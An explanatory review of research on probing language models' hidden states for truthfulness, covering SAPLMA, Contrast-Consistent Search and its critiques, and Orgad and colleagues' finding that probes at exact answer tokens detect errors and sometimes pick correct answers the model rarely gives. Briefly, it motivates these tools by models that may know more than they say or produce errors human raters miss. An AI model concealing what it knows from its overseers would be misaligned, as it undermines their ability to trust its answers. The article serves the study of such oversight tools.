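# "LLMs Know More Than They Show": truthfulness signals inside language models and what the models say

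## The first truth probes: Azaria and Mitchell, and Burns et al.

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers that the user never sees. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) reported that these numbers often indicate when an answer is wrong, most clearly at the words that state the answer. It also found that a model may keep giving a wrong answer even when a classifier reading its internal numbers can pick out the right one. When it appeared, researchers had been trying to detect truth from models' internal numbers for about two years. Two early papers shaped much of this work. One trained a classifier on sentences labeled true or false, and the other tried to work without labels.

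### Hidden states, probes and AUC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the surrounding text. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 2-7b, a small open model from Meta used in several experiments below, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

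A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text, here whether a statement or an answer is true. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. To train a probe, a researcher runs the language model over sentences of known truth, stores the hidden states from a chosen layer and token, and adjusts the weights until $p$ comes out high for true sentences and low for false ones. The language model itself does not change. The test then uses sentences that played no part in the training. A good score means that the hidden states contain the information in a form a simple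 classifier can read. Whether the model draws on that information when it writes is a separate matter.

Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false", so many of these papers also use the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose a probe scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer scores higher in five (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

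### SAPLMA: a classifier trained on labeled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, begin by arguing that a model needs some internal trace of a statement's falsehood to predict well what follows it. After the model produces "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, the next sentence is likely to call this an old misconception. The trace may come too late to prevent the error, because the model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. In their example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening but leaves few true endings, and GPT-4 completed it with a false one ("dwarf planet in our solar system").

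To look for a truthfulness signal inside the model, Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they used table rows to write true sentences ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), then swapped in values from other rows to make false ones ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

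Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence to Llama 2-7b and to OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and recorded hidden states at five layers between the middle of the network and its end. They then trained a feedforward classifier on these states, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The classifier is larger than a linear probe but much smaller than the language model. They named the method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. In each test, they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning which atomic numbers belong to which elements.

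In the published version, average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT and 83 percent for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50. Both figures are for whichever of the five layers did best on the test topics, which inflates them somewhat; the last layer of Llama 2 gave 71 percent. Accuracy also varied by topic, from 69 percent on chemical elements to 92 percent on cities with Llama 2's middle layer. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text contained much more about cities. When they instead gave OPT a few labeled examples and prompted it to judge the statements itself, accuracy was only 54 percent. To check for memorization, they also trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It could then fit only 62.5 percent of its training sentences, compared with 86.4 percent with the real labels.

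Azaria and Mitchell thought the probability a model assigns to a sentence was a worse guide to whether it is true than their classifier, SAPLMA. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it falls with every extra word and every rare one. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of the longer "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", while SAPLMA scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90. But SAPLMA also had trouble with odd wording, and scored the true statement "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 0.05. These examples are illustrations more than a test. A fairer test cancels out length and rarity by comparing the probability of the same words after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", and on that measure OPT reached 56 percent.

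SAPLMA was less accurate on text that the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual sentences, which three people checked against the web. At the best layer, the classifier reached only 64 percent accuracy, with an AUC of 0.76. It labeled about 70 percent of the sentences as true, although slightly fewer than half were, and Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have accepted any sentence that seemed plausible. Choosing a stricter cutoff on 30 percent of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71 percent. In a later re-test, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested SAPLMA on sentences that a model had generated from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probes generalized poorly, and moving the cutoff brought no significant improvement. SAPLMA's good results therefore come mainly from short sentences built from a template.

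### Contrast-Consistent Search: a probe without labels

Supervised probes need people to label statements as true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for cases where people cannot do this, for instance when a model has learned to produce errors that its human raters don't notice. Instead of labels, the method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the logical constraint that the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no.

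The method turns every question into a contrast pair, with one text for each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The two hidden states differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so Burns and colleagues normalize the data to remove the constant difference between "Yes" and "No". They subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$.

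Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero. For a pair with $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts has no consistency loss, but its confidence loss is 0.25. The confidence loss is not enough by itself, because a probe that outputs 0 for everything would reduce it to zero while having a consistency loss of 1. For the final answer, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In this example, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, which means "yes".

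The losses cannot determine which side of the probe stands for truth, because swapping the two numbers in the example leaves the loss at 0.05. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and kept the more accurate one. They also described a way to choose without labels, but the accuracies they reported depend on using the labels for this one choice.

Burns et al. tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after calibration, an adjustment that makes a model choose each of the two answers equally often. The difference between CCS and the models' own answers varied by model, from a gain of almost 13 points on T5 to a loss of 2 on RoBERTa.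 A supervised linear probe on the same hidden states reached 83.7 percent. Its 12.5-point lead over CCS matters more for what follows, since it shows how much readable information the unlabeled search missed.

Burns and colleagues then tried to pull a model's answers away from the truth by opening each prompt with several questions answered wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, output accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Two details in the paper weaken the common interpretation that the model knew more than its answers showed. First, a prefix of *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than imitation of falsehoods, may have caused the drop. Second, CCS held up when it used hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, the half of the network that reads the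 input. With hidden states from the decoder, which writes the output, it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, nearly as much as output accuracy did.

### The objection: other features fit the same losses

The case for CCS assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can also minimize the CCS losses. Take any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds and the reverse when it does not. Both losses are then exactly zero, although the probe reports only whether the number of letters is even. The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it.

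So they ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS accuracy on sentiment dropped to about 50 percent, and a substantial number of the trained probes sorted the reviews perfectly by banana and shed. In a more natural version each prompt included the line "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion in place of the review's sentiment. (The probe need not represent Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues note, it may only register whether the two sentiment words in the text match.)

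Both texts of a pair end in the same word, so it is not obvious how "Banana" can mislead CCS. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model may have a separate direction in its hidden states for the combination of the two words, with "positive" plus "Banana" and "negative" plus "Shed" on one side and the other two combinations on the opposite side. The two texts of a pair then always fall on opposite sides, as the losses require, and subtracting the averages does not remove the direction. Their remedy is to cluster the prompts by what the two texts of a pair share, and to normalize within each cluster. On Mistral-7B this raised CCS from 53 to 77 percent in the random-word test, against 94 percent for a supervised probe. They also found Alice less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. The repair is partial,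 and it does not address a second problem, which Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. A model can simulate what some character believes, and those beliefs will be as consistent under negation as anything one might call the model's own.

Burns had suggested another reply, that truth-like features will be few enough to check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Both views are still conjecture.

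Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 percent without the consistency loss, but fell to between 60 and 70 percent without the confidence loss. The logical idea behind the method, which the consistency loss expresses, therefore contributed little to accuracy, while the confidence loss steered the probe toward directions in which the hidden states vary most. The direction of greatest variation often corresponds to truth, but not always. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the leading direction under their own variant of CCS tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second direction predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time.

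CCS has mostly done poorly in more recent tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that differ in both accuracy and leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. None of the methods they tried, including CCS, was reliable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS probes that did well on general factual questions in an empty context often scored below chance on such questions after a long conversation. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63.0 percent for CCS. That method also uses no labels, but it works from the model's output probabilities,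 so on this test reading the hidden states gave CCS no advantage over using the outputs.

The hidden states may still contain information about truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that a supervised probe worked well in all their experiments, including the banana experiment. Only the attempt to find the right direction without labels failed. Labels solve that problem, but they record what people believe is true, and there is no settled procedure for labeling what a model knows.

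### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues train their probes with labels, but on a different kind of text from the earlier work. SAPLMA's main tests used sentences that Azaria and Mitchell wrote, and CCS attaches both "Yes" and "No" to every question, so the model never has to choose an answer. Such probes measure whether a model can tell true sentences from false ones when someone else supplies them. Orgad and colleagues put questions from ten datasets to four models, two from the Mistral family and two from Llama 3, let them answer at any length, and marked each answer right or wrong, so their probe has to detect the model's own mistakes. It is also less obvious which token to probe than with a short supplied statement. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may write "Hartford" early in a sentence and then continue about the city, which leaves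 the last token far from the one that determines whether the answer is correct.

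## Where the signal is strongest: the tokens that state the answer

Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, disregarding anything the model generates afterwards. In the response about Connecticut's capital, these are the tokens that make up "Hartford". Earlier detectors mostly used the last token of the response or of the question. The paper's first experiment tests whether the exact answer tokens work better.

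### How the detector works

The four models are the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7b and Llama 3-8b. They have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The base versions have learned only to continue text, while the instruct versions have also learned to follow instructions. The ten datasets cover trivia (TriviaQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA, with and without supporting documents), questions from Google searches (Natural Questions), film casts, arithmetic word problems, the sentiment of film reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, and what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande and Winobias). Winobias sentences pair two occupations with "he" or "she", so a model that relies on gender stereotypes will get some wrong.

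For each question, the model writes one answer by greedy decoding, taking the most probable next token at every step. A simple rule then labels the answer as correct if the known answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. Orgad and colleagues checked the rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. The exception was Natural Questions, where the rule rejected some correct answers, so they had a language model grade the answers to that dataset. They left out cases where the model refused to answer.

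The next step is to find the exact answer tokens. When there are only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a review, simple rules can find them. For open questions, a text search finds the known answer inside a correct response. A wrong response does not contain the known answer, so Mistral-7b-instruct is given the question and the response and extracts the short answer. It has up to five attempts, and the extracted text must occur in the response. If every attempt fails, the question is excluded, because otherwise the probe could learn that a missing answer means a wrong one.

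Finally, Orgad and colleagues fit a linear probe (logistic regression) to predict the label from the hidden state at the last exact answer token. They train on 80 percent of the training questions, choose the layer that works best on the other 20 percent, and measure the AUC on separate test questions. The larger datasets have 10,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions.

On open questions, a text search locates the correct answers and a language model locates the wrong ones. If the two methods tended to stop at different kinds of token, the probe could have detected that difference rather than correctness. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-4o to extract the answer from every response, right or wrong. Its probe on the last exact answer token still reached an AUC of 0.78 with Llama 3-8b on TriviaQA, compared with 0.82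 in the original paper, which used five times as many training questions. The extraction method is therefore unlikely to explain most of the signal.

### How the signal changes over a response

Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every layer and at each token from the end of the question onward. The signal is already strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It weakens as the response begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again toward the end of the response, though to a lower level. Probes on the middle and later layers usually work best. Nearly all the datasets and models show this pattern.

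"LLMs Know More Than They Show" compares the probe with two kinds of detector that don't need hidden states. Output-probability baselines use either token probabilities or logits, the raw scores that a model converts into those probabilities. The lowest logit in a response, for example, marks the token the model was least confident about. For P(True), the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". The table gives AUCs for Mistral-7b-instruct.

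| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raises its AUC by 0.10 to 0.18. Taking the lowest logit over only the exact answer tokens also improves its results on TriviaQA and Math, so part of the benefit comes from ignoring irrelevant text and isn't specific to hidden states.

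Orgad and colleagues suggest that the score at the end of the question reflects the model's general ability to answer it. Such information can raise the usual AUC, which compares correct and wrong answers across different questions. A detector that only recognized hard questions could score well without examining any answer. For this reason, *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) also reports a within-question AUC, which compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, however high its ordinary AUC.

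The detection experiment has one answer per question, so it cannot separate information about the question from information about the answer. On Winobias, models make more mistakes on sentences that go against a stereotype, so a probe could score well by recognizing those sentences. The score of 0.82 at the end of the question fits that explanation. The further rise at the exact answer suggests that the answer adds information. A later experiment tests this more directly by having the probe choose among several answers to one question.

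Finding the exact answer in a response takes an extra step, often with a second model. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, avoid this step by letting the detector learn which tokens to use. It scores every token, keeps the few highest scores in each response, and is trained to widen the gap between these scores in right and wrong responses. Sharma and colleagues summarize the whole response instead. For each number in the hidden state, they record the maximum and two extreme values over all the tokens, so that a brief signal affects the summary wherever it occurs.

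### Exceptions in the full results

Orgad and colleagues write that their probe consistently outperforms the other methods, but their appendix shows a few exceptions. Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the probe on the last exact answer token does better than the output-probability baselines and P(True) in 37, ties in one and does worse in two.

The probe loses narrowly on TriviaQA with base Mistral-7b, where it scores 0.84 and the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens scores 0.85. (With base Llama 3, both score 0.82.) Its other loss is larger and comes on the dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. There, the mean logit over base Mistral-7b's exact answer tokens scores 0.93, against 0.84 for the probe. But the mean *probability* of the same tokens scores 0.02, which means it ranks almost every wrong answer above almost every right one. The 0.93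 therefore looks more like the result of a quirk in how the model words its answers to that task than evidence of a good detection method.

On TriviaQA, the probe leads only in the instruct models, by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama 3. Reading the exact answer raises the probe's score for Llama 3 instruct only from 0.81 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, but from 0.82 to 0.95 on Math. For base Llama 3 on film casts, the probe scores slightly higher on the last token of the response (0.82) than on the exact answer (0.80). Those responses probably contain little besides the answer, since the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens scores the same as the lowest logit in the whole response.

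The baselines depend heavily on the set-up. Luo and colleagues also computed the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens for two base versions of Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, and got AUCs of about 0.57, compared with 0.85 in the original paper. When one baseline varies this much, it makes little sense to quote a fixed margin between probes and output probabilities.

In some experiments, a model's outputs predict correctness better than a probe of its internal states. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. In the five largest, a confidence score based on token probabilities beat the probe, by 0.752 to 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their probes were trained on few examples and read the end of the question and the first four positions of the response, regardless of where the exact answer was. The result is compatible with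 that of Orgad and colleagues, but it means that a probe reading the wrong positions can do worse than a much simpler method. Roy and colleagues see timing as the probe's main advantage, since it can flag a likely error before the model starts to answer, while a confidence score requires some output.

Output-based detectors have also improved. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, then combines the average and maximum over a response into one score. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score performed statistically on par with methods that generate several answers per question. The plain means, minima and maxima in the original comparison may therefore understate how well output probabilities can reveal errors.

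### Methods that generate several answers

Orgad and colleagues did not compare their probe with self-consistency or INSIDE, two detectors that sample several answers to the same question. Self-consistency treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error, while INSIDE measures how widely their hidden states scatter. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared both with linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each quantized to about four bits per parameter to save memory. The probes had AUCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while neither sampling method exceeded 0.541.

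This comparison is much less decisive than it looks from the numbers. The benchmarks supplied the answers, in most cases a true one and a false one for the same question. The probe read the hidden states for the supplied answer, while the sampling methods generated new answers from the question alone. They had no information about which supplied answer they were judging, so they could hardly do better than chance. Aiersilan gives the same explanation and expects sampling methods to do better when the task is to judge a model's own answers.

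*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) also used supplied answers. A logistic regression reached an average AUC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated designs improved on it, which lends some support to the simple classifier in the original paper. But a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that such scores do not carry over to a model's own mistakes. The direction that separated supplied true answers from false ones scored 0.477, about chance, on answers the model had generated to questions from the same benchmark. Probes trained on supplied statements, as in SAPLMA, may therefore pick up something different from probes trained on a model's own answers.

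### Two possible sources of the signal

A hidden state at the answer token can contain information from both the question and the answer. Attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, brings in information from the question. The answer may also have features of its own that make it more or less likely to be correct. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these two sources in 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets.

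They first identified the key words of each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in a question about that state's capital. Then they blocked the flow of information from these words. Write $A_l(i,j)$ for the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in layer $l$, and $E_Q$ for the positions of the key words. For a probe that reads layer $k$, they set

$$A_l(i, E_Q) = 0 \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, k \text{ and } i > E_Q$$

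and ran the probe again on the altered hidden states. Where the probe's verdict flipped from correct to wrong or the reverse, they called the case question-anchored. Where it stayed the same, they called it answer-anchored.

The two groups are defined by whether the probe's verdict flips when attention is blocked, so blocking should affect the probe much more in one group than in the other. Other tests give stronger evidence that the groups differ. Before blocking anything, Luo and colleagues measured how strongly the probe's decision depended on information flowing from the question to the answer, and found two separate peaks in the distribution, one of them near zero. Blocking randomly chosen question words had little effect. When they replaced the subject of a question with one from another question, the verdict flipped far more often in the question-anchored group. When the model read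 the answer without any question, the probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

However, the last two tests disturb the question, as the original one did, and a borderline verdict would flip easily in any of them. An unchanged verdict also doesn't mean that the question's content is irrelevant. A response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" restates the question, so a model can recognize it as true without seeing the question.

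The question-anchored answers are more often correct and tend to concern well-known people, places and works, while the answer-anchored answers more often concern obscure ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the link between question and answer when the model has stored the relevant fact, and on patterns in the answer itself when it has not. If so, detecting an error doesn't always require knowing the right answer. But there may be a simpler explanation. If blocking the question mostly pushes the probe toward "wrong", its verdict can flip mainly on answers it had judged correct. Those answers would be more accurate anyway, and probably about better-known subjects.

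The distinction helps with detection. A further probe can predict from the unaltered hidden states which group a case is in, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.93 across the three models in the main results. Luo and colleagues used its prediction to weight two specialized probes, one for each group. This raised the AUC for Llama 3-8b on TriviaQA from 0.776 to 0.812, while combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.787. Their other method uses the prediction to strengthen or weaken attention from the answer to the key words of the question, by amounts learned in training. It raised the AUC to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions.

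## When the model answers wrongly and the probe picks the right answer

Having the probe score several answers to the same question helps show whether it responds to the answer or only to the difficulty of the question. To get these answers, Orgad and colleagues had each model answer every question 30 times at a temperature of 1, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so less likely answers also turn up.

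### Sorting errors by how often they recur

The 30 samples show whether a model keeps making the same mistake or gives a different answer each time. Orgad and colleagues sorted the questions by these patterns. The examples in the table come from Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

| Type | Rule (out of 30 answers) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | Right at least 15 times | "Collar" 30 times, for the item of clothing that classes workers as white or blue |
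| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least 15 times | "Caerleon" 29 times, for a Welsh World Heritage town |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer at least 5 times each, with counts no more than 5 apart | "Q" 15 times and "X" 15 times, for the letter missing from the names of the US states |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 22 names for the author of *The Kill List*, including the right one (Frederick Forsyth) once |
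| Refusal | No answer at least 15 times | |

The types can overlap, and together they cover 96 percent of this model's errors on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues also split the "consistently incorrect" and "many answers" types by whether the right answer ever appears among the 30 answers.

For each type, they trained a probe to tell it from all the others, using the hidden states of the model's greedy answer. On TriviaQA, the AUC for "many answers" was between 0.84 and 0.90 across the four models, and refusals and consistently correct answers were about as easy to predict. The AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for consistent errors and 0.61 to 0.68 for two competing answers. Hidden states therefore show much more clearly when a model is guessing than when it keeps giving the same wrong answer. This may be because a model can produce consistent errors in the same way as facts it recalls correctly, as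 *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues. On Winobias, the AUC for consistent errors was higher, at 0.79 to 0.90. But each Winobias sentence offers only two occupations to choose from, so a question that isn't consistently correct is likely to be consistently incorrect, and detecting one type is nearly the same task as detecting the other.

### Letting the probe choose

In the next experiment, the error-detection probe scored all 30 answers at the last exact answer token, and Orgad and colleagues kept the answer with the highest score. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. A majority vote would pick Caerleon, but the probe picked Blaenavon. Another question asked for the film star famous for her extravagant hats. The model answered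 "Betty Grable" 27 times and "Carmen Miranda" once, and the probe correctly picked Carmen Miranda. Orgad and colleagues chose these examples from the cases where the probe succeeded, so they don't show how often it does. The table gives the accuracy of each method for the same model on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
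| Mostly correct | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right one appears | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Many answers, right one appears | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Many answers, right one never appears | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rise from 0.11 to 0.53 is the paper's most striking result, but it applies only to questions that nobody could pick out without knowing the answers. Majority vote scores zero on these questions by construction, because each was included only if one wrong answer made up at least half the samples. Similar selection makes majority vote almost perfect on the mostly correct questions, where the probe does worse because it sometimes rejects a right answer that the model gave most of the time. The fairest comparison is over all questions, where the probe scores 8 points higher than greedy decoding and 4 points higher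 than majority vote.

Blaenavon is also an extreme case within its group. Across that group, picking one of the 30 answers at random is right 15 percent of the time, so the right answer appeared four or five times on average.

In Orgad and colleagues' tables, the probe also brought large gains on questions where the model gave many answers, including the right one. They write that these gains came on questions where the model gave many answers and never the right one, but they probably named the wrong subtype. No method can pick a right answer from a list that doesn't contain it, and their tables show zero for that subtype.

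Results for the other models are mixed. With base Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.62, slightly below greedy decoding (0.63) and majority vote (0.65). A random pick from that model's samples would score only 0.54, so the probe chose better than chance, but its gain only offset the accuracy lost through random sampling. With base Llama 3, the probe tied with majority vote at 0.68. The gains were often larger on the other tasks. On Math, the probe raised Mistral-7b-instruct's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.70, while majority vote reached 0.57. With Llama 3 instruct, however, the probe and majority vote both scored 0.91.

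This experiment does not compare the probe with the simplest alternative, which would be to keep whichever of the 30 answers the model assigns the highest probability.

### "Inside-Out": hidden knowledge as a ranking

A follow-up study includes that baseline. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, whose team overlaps with the original one, define what it would mean for a model to know more than its outputs show. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

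$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a correct answer to question $q$, $\tilde{a}$ is a wrong one, and $S$ is the scoring method. The bracket is 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, including for ties.

The score can come from the model's outputs or from its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer. For the hidden states, they used a linear probe. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average $K$ exceeds that of every output score by a statistically significant margin.

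Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for two correct answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0, ranked last | 0.980 | 0.465 |
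| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group" and "Stellantis", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of the wrong answers, so $K$ is 2/6. P(True) ranks three pairs correctly and gets no credit for a fourth, in which "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie. The probe ranks all six correctly, so its $K$ is 1. (The original example has one more wrong answer, "BMW engines", which makes the scores 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8.) But $K$ measures only whether the right answers rank above the wrong ones. The probe gives the two right answers scores of only 0.465 and 0.080, so as an error detector with a cutoff of 0.5, it would reject all five answers.

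The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they are hard to guess and usually have a single right answer. The instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each generated 1,000 answers per question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded them. For 64 percent of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it.

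The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any of the output scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40 percent. P(True) was always the best of the output scores, which means the models could often verify an answer they were unlikely to generate. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study tried only three, and a better one would narrow the gap.

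In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck can explain few of these cases. The study's counts for the spouse questions imply that each model gave more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. A more serious possibility is that the probe detects real names rather than correct answers. The reference answers come from Wikidata, a database of real people, works and companies, while some of the sampled answers may be names the model made up. A probe that scored real names higher would rank the reference answer higher without any information about who married whom.

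The gain in accuracy was small. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly, the most probable of the 1,000 samples was right for 22.3 percent, and the probe's choice was right for 23.7 percent. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least accuracy from the probe's choice, rising from 22.7 to 23.7 percent. The two measures can differ because $K$ counts every pair of answers, including easy ones, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

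### Could the labels supply the knowledge?

Knowing a fact usually means more than picking it from a list. Ranking answers is closer to recognition, as when someone can't recall a name but identifies it on sight. Ranking is still a stricter test than detecting a single error, because a probe can reject "Caerleon" without any information that favors "Blaenavon". Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out related facts. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that it is in France, but $K$ does not test this.

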